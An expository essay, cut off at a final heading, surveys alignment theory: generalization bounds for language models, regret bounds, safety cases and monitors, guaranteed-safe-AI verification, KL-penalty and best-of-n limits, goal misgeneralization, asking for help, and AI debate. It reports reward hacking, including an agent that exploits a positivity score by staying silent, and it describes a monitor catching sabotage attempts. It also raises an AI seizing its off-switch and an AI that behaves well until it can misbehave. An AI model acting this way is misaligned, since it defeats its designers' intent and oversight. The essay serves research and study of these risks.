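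Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, reaches similar advice from theory. He models alignment as a conversation. N agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages until their estimates of each of M objectives agree to within ε with high probability. He proves that in some cases any method of doing this must exchange at least on the order of

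M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits, even if the agents reason perfectly and have unlimited computing power.

This bound is manageable unless the list of objectives is astronomically long, for example with a separate objective for every possible situation. Ignoring the constant factor, ten agents with a thousand objectives and ε = 0.01 would need about 660,000 bits, or 83 kilobytes. Nayebi therefore recommends agreeing on a short list of values.

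His result on rare events matters more for testing. Agents with limited computing power learn about each other's beliefs by sampling, and he constructs a case where two agents' beliefs differ only by a small amount ν. Any protocol of the type he studies must then draw on the order of 1/ν samples before the first message, or about 5 × 10^21 if ν is e^(−50). He concludes that in large state spaces some reward hacking, where a system gets a high score in ways its designers didn't intend, will always escape notice, and that people should concentrate on the parts that matter most for safety. The result rules out finding every rare hazard by sampling alone, but it doesn't apply to methods that also use a network's weights, such as the Alignment Research Center's estimators.

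### Error bounds for real networks

Learning theory is often criticised for failing to explain even the ordinary accuracy of deep networks. The finite-class bound requires about a trillion examples for a modest network, and in 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that tightening the arithmetic wouldn't be enough. They trained standard image networks on 50,000 pictures with randomly chosen labels, and the networks learned the labels perfectly. Such a network can only guess on new pictures, but the same architecture does well on them after training on the correct labels. A bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples must hold in both cases, so it can't guarantee anything better than guessing.

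Two years later, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter found a problem with proofs that bound the gap between training error and true error for every network in a set at once. They described settings where such proofs fail even if the set contains only networks that training finds. Each of these networks was right about nearly all new data but wrong about a specially constructed data set. That data set was as likely to occur as any other sample, so the proof had to allow for it, and the bound came out close to 100 per cent.

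The main reply has been to prove bounds that depend on the particular network. The weights p(h), fixed in advance to favour short descriptions, serve here too, in a formula that allows for some errors on the m training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/p(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

The added term is smaller for networks that compress better. Theorists call a bound non-vacuous if it guarantees better performance than guessing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) traces such bounds back to Dziugaite and Roy, who in 2017 obtained one for a three-layer network that recognised handwritten digits.

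Language models came later, partly because the words in a document aren't independent. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues dealt with this in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) by treating each token (a word or part of a word) as a fresh draw given the text before it, which let them count 1.2 trillion tokens as data. They applied the method to LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights, after rounding each weight to two bits. The rounded model takes up about 1.4 × 10^11 bits, which by the formula adds about 20 percentage points to its error rate. At 16 bits per weight, the addition would be about 57 points.

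They proved that the rounded model's first choice for the next token is wrong at most 58.26 per cent of the time, compared with 99.99 per cent for a random guess. Its average loss is at most 6.39 bits per token, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 84 equally likely tokens rather than all 32,000 in its vocabulary. The version with 7 billion weights had a tighter bound of 4.28 bits.

These guarantees cover the rounded models, not the originals. They apply only to predicting a freshly drawn next token after a passage that occurs in the data. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this still measures real generalisation, because many passages could continue in many ways, but the theorem does not cover a user's new question.

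The bounds need not get worse as models grow. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models whose training data grow in step with their size, at about 20 tokens per weight. Its bound accounts for how much the loss varies from token to token, and it tightens as the models get larger. In a typical case, the guaranteed loss is about 2.6 bits per token above a training loss of about 2.9 bits, while guessing would give a loss of nearly 16 bits. Other bounds are barely non-vacuous. For GPT-2 Small, *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for guessing, and the bound rises to 20.11 with less calibration data.

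The most useful bounds so far concern fine-tuning. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a model with 4 billion weights on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. Because the original model was fixed in advance, they had to compress only the change to it.

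They first trained a "teacher" without worrying about size. They then trained a "student" to imitate it by adjusting very few numbers, and rounded each of these to one of five values. In three of the four subjects, the added term was 7 to 8 percentage points, which implies a change of around 7,000 bits, or less than a kilobyte. The student kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's accuracy. Its guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above that of the original model and only 6 to 11 points below its own measured accuracy.

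*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that a naive bound can be useless even when a developer changes only the prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible prompts of 20 tokens. If the developer uses 100 examples to pick one and treats all prompts as equally likely beforehand, the formula adds more than 100 percentage points to the error rate. The remedy is again to give more weight in advance to prompts that are likely to work.

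Theory can now produce meaningful numbers for large language models, but an ordinary test often produces better ones. If a developer sets aside 4,096 questions and never uses them to choose the model, the model's true accuracy is, with 95 per cent confidence, at most 1.9 percentage points below its score on them. Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for a separate set of labelled questions, which, unlike their main bounds, has no term for the size of the change. The main bounds are valuable mostly as evidence about why training works. Like the finite-class bound, they cover only average error on questions similar to those in the data.

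### Whether powerful learners can have strong guarantees

In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes raises the more basic concern that human-level learning algorithms with strong guarantees may not exist.

Byrnes's argument starts from the need to invent concepts. To predict how well a researcher's new idea will work, an AI may have to come up with the idea first. He compares this with a video game, where a player has many possible moves and, until much later, only hints about which are good. In his view, a learner must likewise explore lines of thought and be rewarded for the fruitful ones. It would set itself subgoals, plan how to reach them and learn which habits of thinking work. An AI with these abilities could work out that taking control of its off-switch would help it keep learning.

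Byrnes therefore expects any proof of a regret bound for such a learner to contain a long lemma showing that the algorithm is aligned. Proving that lemma would solve the hard problem, and the regret bound would then add little.

Kosoy regards human brains, and to some extent deep learning, as evidence that suitable algorithms exist. No algorithm can learn everything, so these must be good at learning some particular range of hypotheses. She thinks this range probably has a simple mathematical description, because the algorithms work on so many different problems. If so, theorists could prove how well an algorithm learns within it. She answers the objection that nobody can list the concepts in advance by arguing that a theorem about every x doesn't require anyone to imagine each x. AlphaGo's programmers didn't foresee its Go strategies either. She compares the regret bound with a cryptographic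 proof, which rules out attacks without listing them.

She accepts that a powerful learner has to direct its own thinking, and is trying to capture this mathematically in what she calls Turing reinforcement learning. But she doesn't see what Byrnes's lemma could be other than a performance guarantee, which would make his argument circular. He replies that alignment is about what the algorithm is trying to do, and that its outputs are only a consequence of that.

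Brains show that powerful learners are possible, but not that anyone can describe them simply enough to prove a useful bound, let alone one that would rule out rare disasters. Byrnes has a hunch about future proofs, which he holds with low confidence. A regret bound for a learner that chooses its own lines of thought, proved without analysing the learner's goals, would be strong evidence against it. He also wants theorems about alignment, which he considers very hard but not necessarily impossible.

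### Iteration and layers

Security engineers routinely deal with intelligent opponents and rarely have a proof that a whole system is safe. *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts that the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks co-wrote, takes them as a model. These engineers improve security step by step rather than look for a solution that makes every failure impossible. Even RSA, a public-key system widely used on the internet, relies on the unproved assumption that factoring large numbers is hard.

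A reader replied that cryptography has nevertheless produced valuable results by aiming at rigorous guarantees under stated assumptions. Hendrycks and his co-author agreed, but said that encryption is a small part of security, since a proof about an algorithm doesn't protect anyone's private key. They also think theory has less to offer deep learning than it has offered cryptography. The reader accepted both points but still thought theoretical work was worth pursuing. They disagreed about how much effort to spend on it, and *Pragmatic AI Safety* presents its approach as a complement to others, not a replacement.

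One argument for layering safeguards is arithmetic. If three safeguards each miss one attack in a hundred, and they fail independently, only one attack in a million gets past all three. A developer can measure each safeguard's miss rate with a few thousand trials, far fewer than the three million needed to confirm the combined rate directly. But if all three use similar language models, and one attack in a thousand gets past them all for the same reason, the combined rate is at least one in a thousand, and testing each safeguard separately wouldn't show it.

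Iteration has a different weakness, which is that it relies on being able to recover from failures. An engineer who repairs a system after each failure is like a learner that explores by trial and error. A bank can refund a stolen payment and patch its software, but if a failure is a trap, meaning a state with no way back, there is no chance to apply the lesson. Iteration can still help if smaller failures come first and have the same causes. That is an empirical assumption, and it might be false for an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to succeed at misbehaving.

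### Assurance before the theory arrives

Developers who are already building powerful systems can't wait for a mature theory of learning. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an "evidence dilemma" for work on artificial general intelligence. Because the harm could be severe, developers have to prepare safeguards before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that would make those safeguards necessary. DeepMind describes its plan as exploratory and expects to change it as new ideas and evidence come in.

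A safety case can organise incomplete evidence into a written argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. An AI developer might argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, or that a monitor would catch any attempt to use that ability.

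Such a case shows how much each test contributes. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts at sabotage and the monitor catches them all. The developer can conclude that the monitor misses at most about 1 in 100 attempts of that kind. The developer needs separate evidence that a capable model would make attempts of that kind. If the model can use tools during training, the safety case also has to cover the training run, because tests of the finished model would come too late.

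Lack of time is a reason not to rely on theory alone, but a theorem can still be part of a safety case. AI systems may also speed up both kinds of work. If an AI does alignment research, people still have to judge the results. They can score an experiment automatically, but the AI may find a way to exploit the score, and a loose conceptual argument is even harder to judge. A formal proof is easier to delegate because a small program can check every step, so people don't have to trust whoever wrote it. They would still have to check that the theorem is the one they wanted.

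### Proving things about outputs

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out an approach called guaranteed safe AI, which is based on the same advantage. It uses a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, and can give a proof about an AI's output, such as a plan or a program, that doesn't depend on how the AI learned to produce it.

An AI has designed a controller for an imaginary water tank 10 metres deep. According to the world model, inflow raises the water level by at most 0.2 metres a minute, and opening a valve lowers it by 0.5 metres a minute. The specification is that the tank never overflows. At the start of each minute, the controller opens the valve for that minute if the level is above 9 metres, and otherwise keeps it shut.

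If the water level is at or below 9 metres at the start of a minute, it is no higher than 9.2 metres at the end. If it starts between 9 and 9.2 metres, the valve opens and the level falls by at least 0.3 metres. A level that starts at or below 9.2 metres therefore stays at or below 9.2 metres forever. No number of tests could establish this, and this proof is equally valid whether the controller came from an engineer or from a neural network that nobody understands.

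Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up the Safeguarded AI programme, originally directed by Dalrymple, to develop this approach for practical use. How widely the approach can be applied depends on which outputs people can check and how good their world models are.

There are mathematical limits to checking programs. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI and decides which may run. One rule is that a program must never open a safe. The gatekeeper can detect any violation by running the program for long enough, but no set of checkable rules can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one.

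One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, unsettled since 1742, is true. He also shows that any sound rulebook of n bits leaves out some safe program of about n bits, so adding rules never completes it. Some other requirements are worse, such as that a program must eventually answer every request, because the gatekeeper can't reliably confirm either compliance or violation. A time limit makes every case decidable, but for some programs a checker that is always right has to run for nearly the whole limit.

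These theorems rule out a perfect gatekeeper, but a useful one doesn't have to approve every safe program. It can reject any program submitted without a safety proof, and an AI can get its program approved by choosing one that is easy to prove safe, like the tank controller. The gatekeeper will also reject some useful programs. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty came from adversarial programs rather than typical ones.

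The world model is a more serious weakness. If a storm raises the inflow to 0.6 metres a minute, the level rises by 0.1 metres a minute even with the valve open, and a tank at 9.2 metres overflows after eight minutes. The proof is still valid, but it assumes a smaller inflow. Although engineers understand water tanks well, nobody has a comparable model of how people will respond to a persuasive message, or of everything a new organism might do outside the laboratory. A specification for such cases would also need a mathematical definition of harm.

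Evidence for a world model has to come from observation, so it has the same limits as testing. If the inflow stayed within its limit on each of 3,000 recorded days, and the days were independent, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the daily chance of exceeding that limit. This bound still allows the inflow to exceed its limit about once every three years, and it assumes that future weather will resemble the recorded weather.

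## Does a safety guarantee survive the step to a practical algorithm?

Without a world model good enough to check a system's outputs, people have to rely more on how the system learns. The proposal to model practical learners on provably safe ones depends on how much of the safety guarantee survives in the practical version. Engineers have adapted algorithms with proven guarantees for decades, but most of the evidence from that work concerns performance rather than safety.

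### Q-learning, TRPO and Adam

In 1992 Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that Q-learning's table of action values converges to the correct values if the rewards are bounded, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the size of the corrections shrinks at a suitable rate. Each correction moves an entry towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of the best action's value in the next state. Learning from estimates in this way is called bootstrapping. It works in a table because the discount factor, γ, is less than 1, so an error in one state's value shrinks each time it passes back to an earlier state.

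This argument fails when states share parameters. Suppose a program estimates the value of state 1 as w and the value of state 2 as 2w, where w is an adjustable number. All rewards are zero, so w should be zero. State 1 leads to state 2, and the program learns only from that step. With γ = 0.99, the target for state 1 is 1.98w. If w is positive, the target exceeds the current estimate, so the program raises w, which raises the target again. If each correction closes a tenth of the gap, w grows from 1 to about 11,500 in a hundred corrections. If the program instead stored a separate value for each state in a table, state 2's value would stay fixed and state 1's would settle at 0.99 times that.

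Leemon Baird showed in 1995 that the estimates can diverge even when they are simple weighted sums. Most researchers then kept to linear methods, which had better guarantees, as *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) recounts. That paper introduced the deep Q-network, which has all three ingredients that *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) identifies as dangerous in combination: shared parameters, bootstrapping, and learning about one way of acting from data produced by another. The network trained on random samples of stored experience to reduce the instability, and it beat earlier methods on six of seven Atari games.

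The instability remained. *Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* (2020) describes deep networks as showing "soft divergence", in which estimates go badly wrong without growing forever. Such errors are easy to notice. For example, if no reward exceeds 1 and γ = 0.99, no true value can exceed 100, so an estimate of 1,000 must be wrong. *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* (2019) provides some of the missing theory by proving convergence rates for a simplified deep Q-network that learns from independent samples instead of stored experience.

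A second precedent is trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2015. It started from a theorem about changing a policy in small steps:

reward of the new policy ≥ predicted reward − C × D.

The prediction uses data gathered with the old policy. KL divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and D is its largest value between the old and new policies in any state. An algorithm that always maximised the right-hand side would never make its policy worse. But C is large. If γ = 0.99 and no action is more than 1 unit better or worse than the old policy's average, C is about 39,600. A step with D = 0.01 then has a penalty of 396, while the predicted gain can be at most 100.

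Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a limit of 0.01 on the average divergence, so the first practical version lacked the guarantee. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from 2017, replaced the limit with "clipping". Once an update has made a good action about 20 per cent more likely, raising its probability further no longer improves PPO's objective. In 2020 Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested the parts of PPO separately. They found that much of its advantage over TRPO came from details of the code, such as how it scaled rewards, and that clipping alone didn't keep the changes within the intended range. PPO still became a standard method, including for language models.

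Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published Adam, a method for adjusting a network's weights, in 2014 with a proof of a regret bound for convex problems, which have no false minima. In 2018 Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar found an error in the proof and gave a simple problem on which Adam fails. The task is to choose a number x between −1 and 1 when the slope of the error repeats the pattern 3, −1, −1. The average slope is positive, so the best choice is −1. But Adam divides each slope by a running estimate of how large recent slopes have been. With a short memory, the three slopes become roughly 1.05, −0.76 and −0.97. Their sum is negative, so x drifts to 1, the worst choice. Reddi and colleagues proposed a corrected version with a valid proof, but most developers went on using Adam. Yushun Zhang and colleagues later proved that Adam converges on many problems if its memory is long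 enough.

These precedents support the hope Kosoy expressed to Petillo that practical algorithms could be "arguably analogous" to idealised ones. Theory supplied useful designs even where the theorem no longer applied or had never been true. But developers could do without a guarantee because they could see how each version scored and discard those that did badly. PPO's history also shows that people can credit an inherited component with results that come mostly from something else.

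### Picking the best of several samples

One safety bound carries over to a very common technique without any approximation. In best-of-n sampling, a system draws n candidate answers from a base policy, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. It can return an action only if that action appears among the candidates, so

probability of returning an action ≤ n × its probability under the base policy.

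Any harm that the score leaves out is therefore at most n times as great, in expectation, as under the base policy. Taylor's quantilizer has the same bound with 1/q in place of n. Best-of-100 optimises slightly less strongly than a quantilizer with q = 0.01, because in 37 per cent of cases none of its candidates is in the top hundredth.

The guarantee can become useless when the base policy is a learned imitation of people. Suppose people never take certain dangerous actions, but the imitation gives them a combined probability of 1 in 1,000. This error hardly affects how accurately the imitation predicts people, because it lowers the probability of everything they actually do by only 0.1 per cent. With n = 1,000 candidates, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is dangerous, and a flawed score may well rank it highest. The theorem is still true, but it only limits the probability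 of a dangerous action to n times its probability under the imitation, which here is 1,000 × 1/1,000, or 100 per cent.

Repeated selection also weakens the bound, as it does for quantilizers. Picking the best of four candidates at each of 20 steps can make a particular sequence about a trillion (4^20) times as likely as it is under the base policy. Selection at each step may also take the system into situations that the people it imitates never faced, where the imitation is least reliable.

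Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning instead, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that is best under such a penalty:

new probability ∝ base probability × e^(reward/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no answer becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely. For β = 0.2 that factor is 148, but for β = 0.05 it is about 485 million. The bound also assumes that training finds the best policy exactly, while PPO finds only an approximation to it.

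### Staying close to an imitation

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, examined whether such a penalty keeps an agent close to the people whom the base model imitates. The answer depends on a property of KL divergence. The divergence of policy A from policy B is the average, over the actions that A takes, of

ln(A's probability of the action ÷ B's probability of it),

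measured in units called nats. It is infinite if A ever does something that B never does, but B may do things that A never does at only a small cost.

Training an imitation keeps the human's divergence from the imitation small, and the penalty does the same for the agent's divergence from the imitation. For safety, the agent's divergence from the human should also be small, but the other two don't guarantee this. If the human never presses a certain button, while the imitation and the agent each press it once in 1,000 times, the first two divergences are about 0.001 and zero, but the agent's divergence from the human is infinite.

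The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable model of the human and gives more weight to shorter programs. For any program that predicts the human well, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward. The imitator can't rule out the longer program, because both fit the past equally well. If the longer program is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the other's weight. An agent could then wait for the event and switch to the high-reward behaviour with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats, however long it continued afterwards.

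More training data help very little because they rule out only events that have already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. Switching to total variation distance, a common alternative measure, may make matters worse, because the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward, even if the imitation of the human is perfect.

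Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A separate program rewarded the agent for how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent's base policy was also Mixtral, and the agent had a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation. They built this limit into the agent's network because they had found the usual per-token penalty hard to tune.

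The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, which made a long exchange of silences a reliable way to score. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early on to establish the pattern, after which staying silent used almost none. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it managed this only in part. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teacher better than the 20-nat agent 88.7 per cent of the time and better than the 10-nat agent 84.7 per cent of the time.

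A longer conversation with the same total budget was no safer, even though it allowed less divergence per token. Silence was about as common as before with the 10-nat agent and more common with the 20-nat one. Once the agent had used enough of its budget to establish the pattern, it could keep it up for the rest of the conversation.

A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the base model gives it a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 training conversations had a teacher who repeatedly said nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". They infer that the agent was further from the human writers than from the model, but they couldn't measure this. They also acknowledge that silence wasn't simple for the reason the theorem gives, which is that the behaviour is optimal, and that today's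 systems are too weak to show the full effect. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can steer a learned imitation of people towards simple behaviour unlike theirs, but not that a catastrophe would follow.

In theory, the cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda described in 2021 solves the problem. As long as the true model of the human stays on the imitator's shortlist, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human does. An agent's divergence from the human is then at most its divergence from the imitator, so limiting the agent to 10 nats from the imitator also keeps it within 10 nats of the human. When the imitator's probabilities are too low for the agent to act within that limit, the agent has to stop or ask for help.

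Nobody knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently. One idea is to train several networks and use the lowest probability that any of them gives to an action. But if their probabilities for a dangerous action range from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000, the lowest is still 1 in 2,000, while the human might never take that action. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this approach where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities.

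### Asking for help in a changed game

The asking-for-help theorems have inspired more experiments. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. In the test levels it could be anywhere. Agents trained with PPO tended to run past it to the right-hand wall, because they had learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

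In 1,000 test levels, the agent could ask a second agent, trained on the changed game, to choose its next move. Some versions asked when the agent's own action probabilities showed uncertainty. Others asked when an anomaly detector flagged the image or the agent's internal features. Every version did better than an agent with no help, but asking at random moments clearly beat the methods based on action probabilities and did about as well as the anomaly detectors.

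The agents that relied on their action probabilities asked for help mostly at the wall, after passing the coin. To see what was possible, Trinh and colleagues also trained helpers on the test levels themselves, which a developer couldn't normally do. A helper that saw the whole image asked on 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A helper that saw only the original agent's internal features asked on 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin and 13.4 per cent without it. It had learned to ask near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features probably don't represent the coin at all.

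This is a serious problem for using Plaut's theorem, which requires a measure of similarity that places two situations far apart if they call for different actions. Training gave the agent no reason to record where the coin was, since running right always worked. The agent's features for a level with the coin in the middle may therefore be almost identical to those for a familiar level.

Later work had mixed results. Plaut reports a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues, in which the mentor takes over for the rest of the level after the first request. Two simple rules did best: asking when the agent's most likely action had a low probability, and asking with a fixed probability at every step. The second rule works because an agent that has been running for a long time without success probably needs help. In CoinRun, running to the wrong place does no harm, so there is still time to ask.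 Plaut suggests changing the game so that reaching the wrong goal kills the agent.

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. They trained and tested more than 2,600 policies for deciding who should act. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random was again surprisingly strong. In 10 environments, a policy trained with access to the test conditions did substantially better than the best ordinary method, so the ordinary methods had room for improvement.

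Before seeing the new conditions, a developer also has to decide how readily the agent should ask for help. Danesh and colleagues simulated the change by training a weaker agent and letting the original one act as its expert. They left out environments where they couldn't make this simulation match the real change closely enough. Their results therefore come from cases where someone already knew roughly how badly the agent would do, which a developer wouldn't know.

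With language models, the simplest version is to tell the model that it may stop. Plaut describes an experiment by Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) with 12 models and 144 simulated tasks using tools such as web browsers. One prompt told the model to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences. On scales from 0 to 3, average safety rose by 0.40 and average helpfulness fell by 0.03. A shorter prompt that only mentioned the option of quitting raised safety by 0.17. The first prompt resembles the principle behind the Bayesian guardrail, but the model doesn't keep a set of theories or calculate which are plausible. The experiment also lacked a comparison with a prompt that only told the model to be careful, so the option of quitting may not have caused the improvement.

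A practical approximation can keep one part of an idealised algorithm and lose another, as uncertainty estimates in language models show. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Models tuned for chat gave higher probabilities to correct answers, but the probabilities didn't match how often the models were right. A rule that sends the least certain cases to a person can still work, but a theorem that requires a harmful action's estimated probability to be below an exact threshold can't be applied to these probabilities as they stand.

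Some researchers keep the theorem much closer to the practical algorithm. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts from an existing policy and uses a learned model of the world to improve it. The paper proves that total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, using a bound on the learned model's error. Anyone who used a neural network as the model would have to check separately that this bound held. The theorem also assumes that learning happens in episodes, so unlike Plaut's, it doesn't cover an agent with only one lifetime.

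### Losses that tests miss

Testing usually reveals a loss of performance quickly, but it can miss an increase in rare disasters. If an approximation lowers an agent's success rate from 90 to 85 per cent, a thousand trials will probably reveal it. If the approximation raises the rate of disasters from 1 in 10 million decisions to 1 in 100,000, a test of 10,000 decisions still has about a 90 per cent chance of showing no disasters. The system could cause about ten disasters in its first million decisions in use.

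The main reason to doubt that safety methods would repeat the success of deep Q-networks, PPO and Adam is that developers try many versions of an algorithm and keep those that score best. This removes visible faults but not hidden ones. It may even favour hidden faults, because an imitator or guardrail that overlooks hypotheses acts more readily and so looks better on ordinary measures.

More tests of the usual kind may not help, because an agent with the wrong goal can behave perfectly on them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training methods in three small games, each with an intended goal and a substitute that an agent might learn instead. Agents from nearly every training set-up scored well on levels where both goals call for the same behaviour. The difference between good and bad training showed only on levels where the goals conflict. On those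 levels, low-scoring agents often pursued the substitute skilfully, although nobody had rewarded them for it.

Experimenters who know which property a proof relies on can test that property directly instead of waiting for a disaster. The proof for the cautious imitator relies on the imitator never giving an action a higher probability than the teacher does. Nobody can measure a person's exact probabilities, but a language model's can be calculated, so one could serve as the teacher. A second model would learn to imitate it from samples, and an agent would then be trained with its divergence from the second model limited to 10 nats. The experimenters could calculate the agent's divergence from the teacher, which Cohen and colleagues had to guess. They could also search for actions to which the second model gives a higher probability than the teacher does, especially in situations missing from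 the samples.

On small problems, a practical algorithm can be compared directly with the idealised one. In the example with the travel agent and the three fussy clients, a computer can keep track of all 531,441 models exactly. Experimenters could replace these models with a handful of neural networks and record each recommendation the networks make when the exact version would have asked for help. An approximation in name only might match the exact version's average score and overall rate of asking, but ask at the wrong times.

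In Plaut's lethal version of CoinRun, when the agent asks for help would be decisive, because an agent that asks only after reaching the wrong goal would already be dead. Dangerous levels could make up a tenth of the test instead of one in a million, so a few thousand levels would be enough to compare methods. Experimenters should also hide some kinds of danger from the developers until the test, or the developers may train the agent to recognise them.

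It would also help to remove the component taken from the theorem and keep everything else the same, as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues did with PPO's clipping. If the agent causes just as many disasters with the component as without it, resembling the proved algorithm isn't making the agent safer. The comparison should include agents trained harder to maximise a flawed reward, because a safeguard that seems unnecessary under weak optimisation may matter when optimisation is stronger.

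All these experiments would be evidence only about the systems tested, so Kosoy's warning about extrapolating from test results applies to them too. A measurement at one model size wouldn't settle much, because researchers would need to know whether the gap between the practical algorithm and the idealised one shrinks or grows with larger models and longer training.

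## Debate as a test case: from proof system to training method

Debate is a useful case for comparing an idealised method with its practical versions because researchers have both proved theorems about it and tested it with people and language models. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalises the loser. Once trained, a system can answer questions without holding a debate.

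The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie in a debate than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues regard this as an empirical question whose answer depends on the setting, but they also proved a theorem about an ideal setting where it is true.

### A judge who checks one step

The theorem replaces the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, and assumes that both debaters play perfectly. For every problem in PSPACE, there is such a judge that always picks the debater with the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the question, however long it takes.

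A polynomial-time judge working alone can answer only the questions in P. If an AI system supplies solutions for the judge to check, the judge can answer the questions in NP. Adding a second system that objects to the solutions extends the range further, as does each additional reply. With polynomially many turns, the judge can answer exactly the questions in PSPACE. The answer to a question is then "yes" exactly when Alice, who argues for yes, can choose each statement in turn so that the judge finally accepts, whatever Bob replies along the way. Computer scientists already knew that every PSPACE problem has this form, so the proof takes two lines. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, but nearly all computer scientists believe it is much larger.

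Irving and colleagues use counting primes as one example. There are 18 primes below 64, but suppose Alice claims 19. She has to split the range in half and give a count for each half, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to 19. At least one count must then be too high. Bob picks a half where it is, Alice splits that half again, and they continue until a single number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves |
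|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 18 | 11 and 8 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 7 | 4 and 4 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 3 | 2 and 2 |
| 48–55 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 48–51 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 48–49 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 |

Alice now has to claim that 49 is prime. The judge finds that it is 7 × 7, and Bob wins. The judge has done six additions and checked one number, without needing to know the true counts. A range of a trillion numbers would take only about 40 rounds. If Alice had given the right count at the start, Bob would have had no false half to pick.

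But Bob has to do the counting himself to know which half is wrong. The best method Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes of up to 400 bits takes roughly 2^200 steps, which no computer will ever complete. This doesn't affect the theorem, because it puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. The theorem also lets the theorist choose a judge to suit the problem, whereas a developer has to use people as they are. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity theory only an analogy.

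### Flaws that neither side can find

Limited computing power also gives a liar an advantage. This is known as the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it came up in experiments with human debaters.

Suppose x is the product of two secret random primes of 1,024 bits each, and Alice claims that x is prime. A standard test quickly shows both debaters that x isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice splits the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but working out which would help to factor x, and Bob can't do that. If he guesses which range to challenge at every stage, his chance of ending on the factor is about 1 in 10^308. Otherwise the debate ends on a number that doesn't divide x, and Alice wins without knowing where the flaw in her argument is either.

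In this example the judge could run the test. A long argument about research strategy or a design's safety may have no such test, and Bob may be confident that the conclusion is wrong but unable to find the mistake.

### Writing out the whole argument

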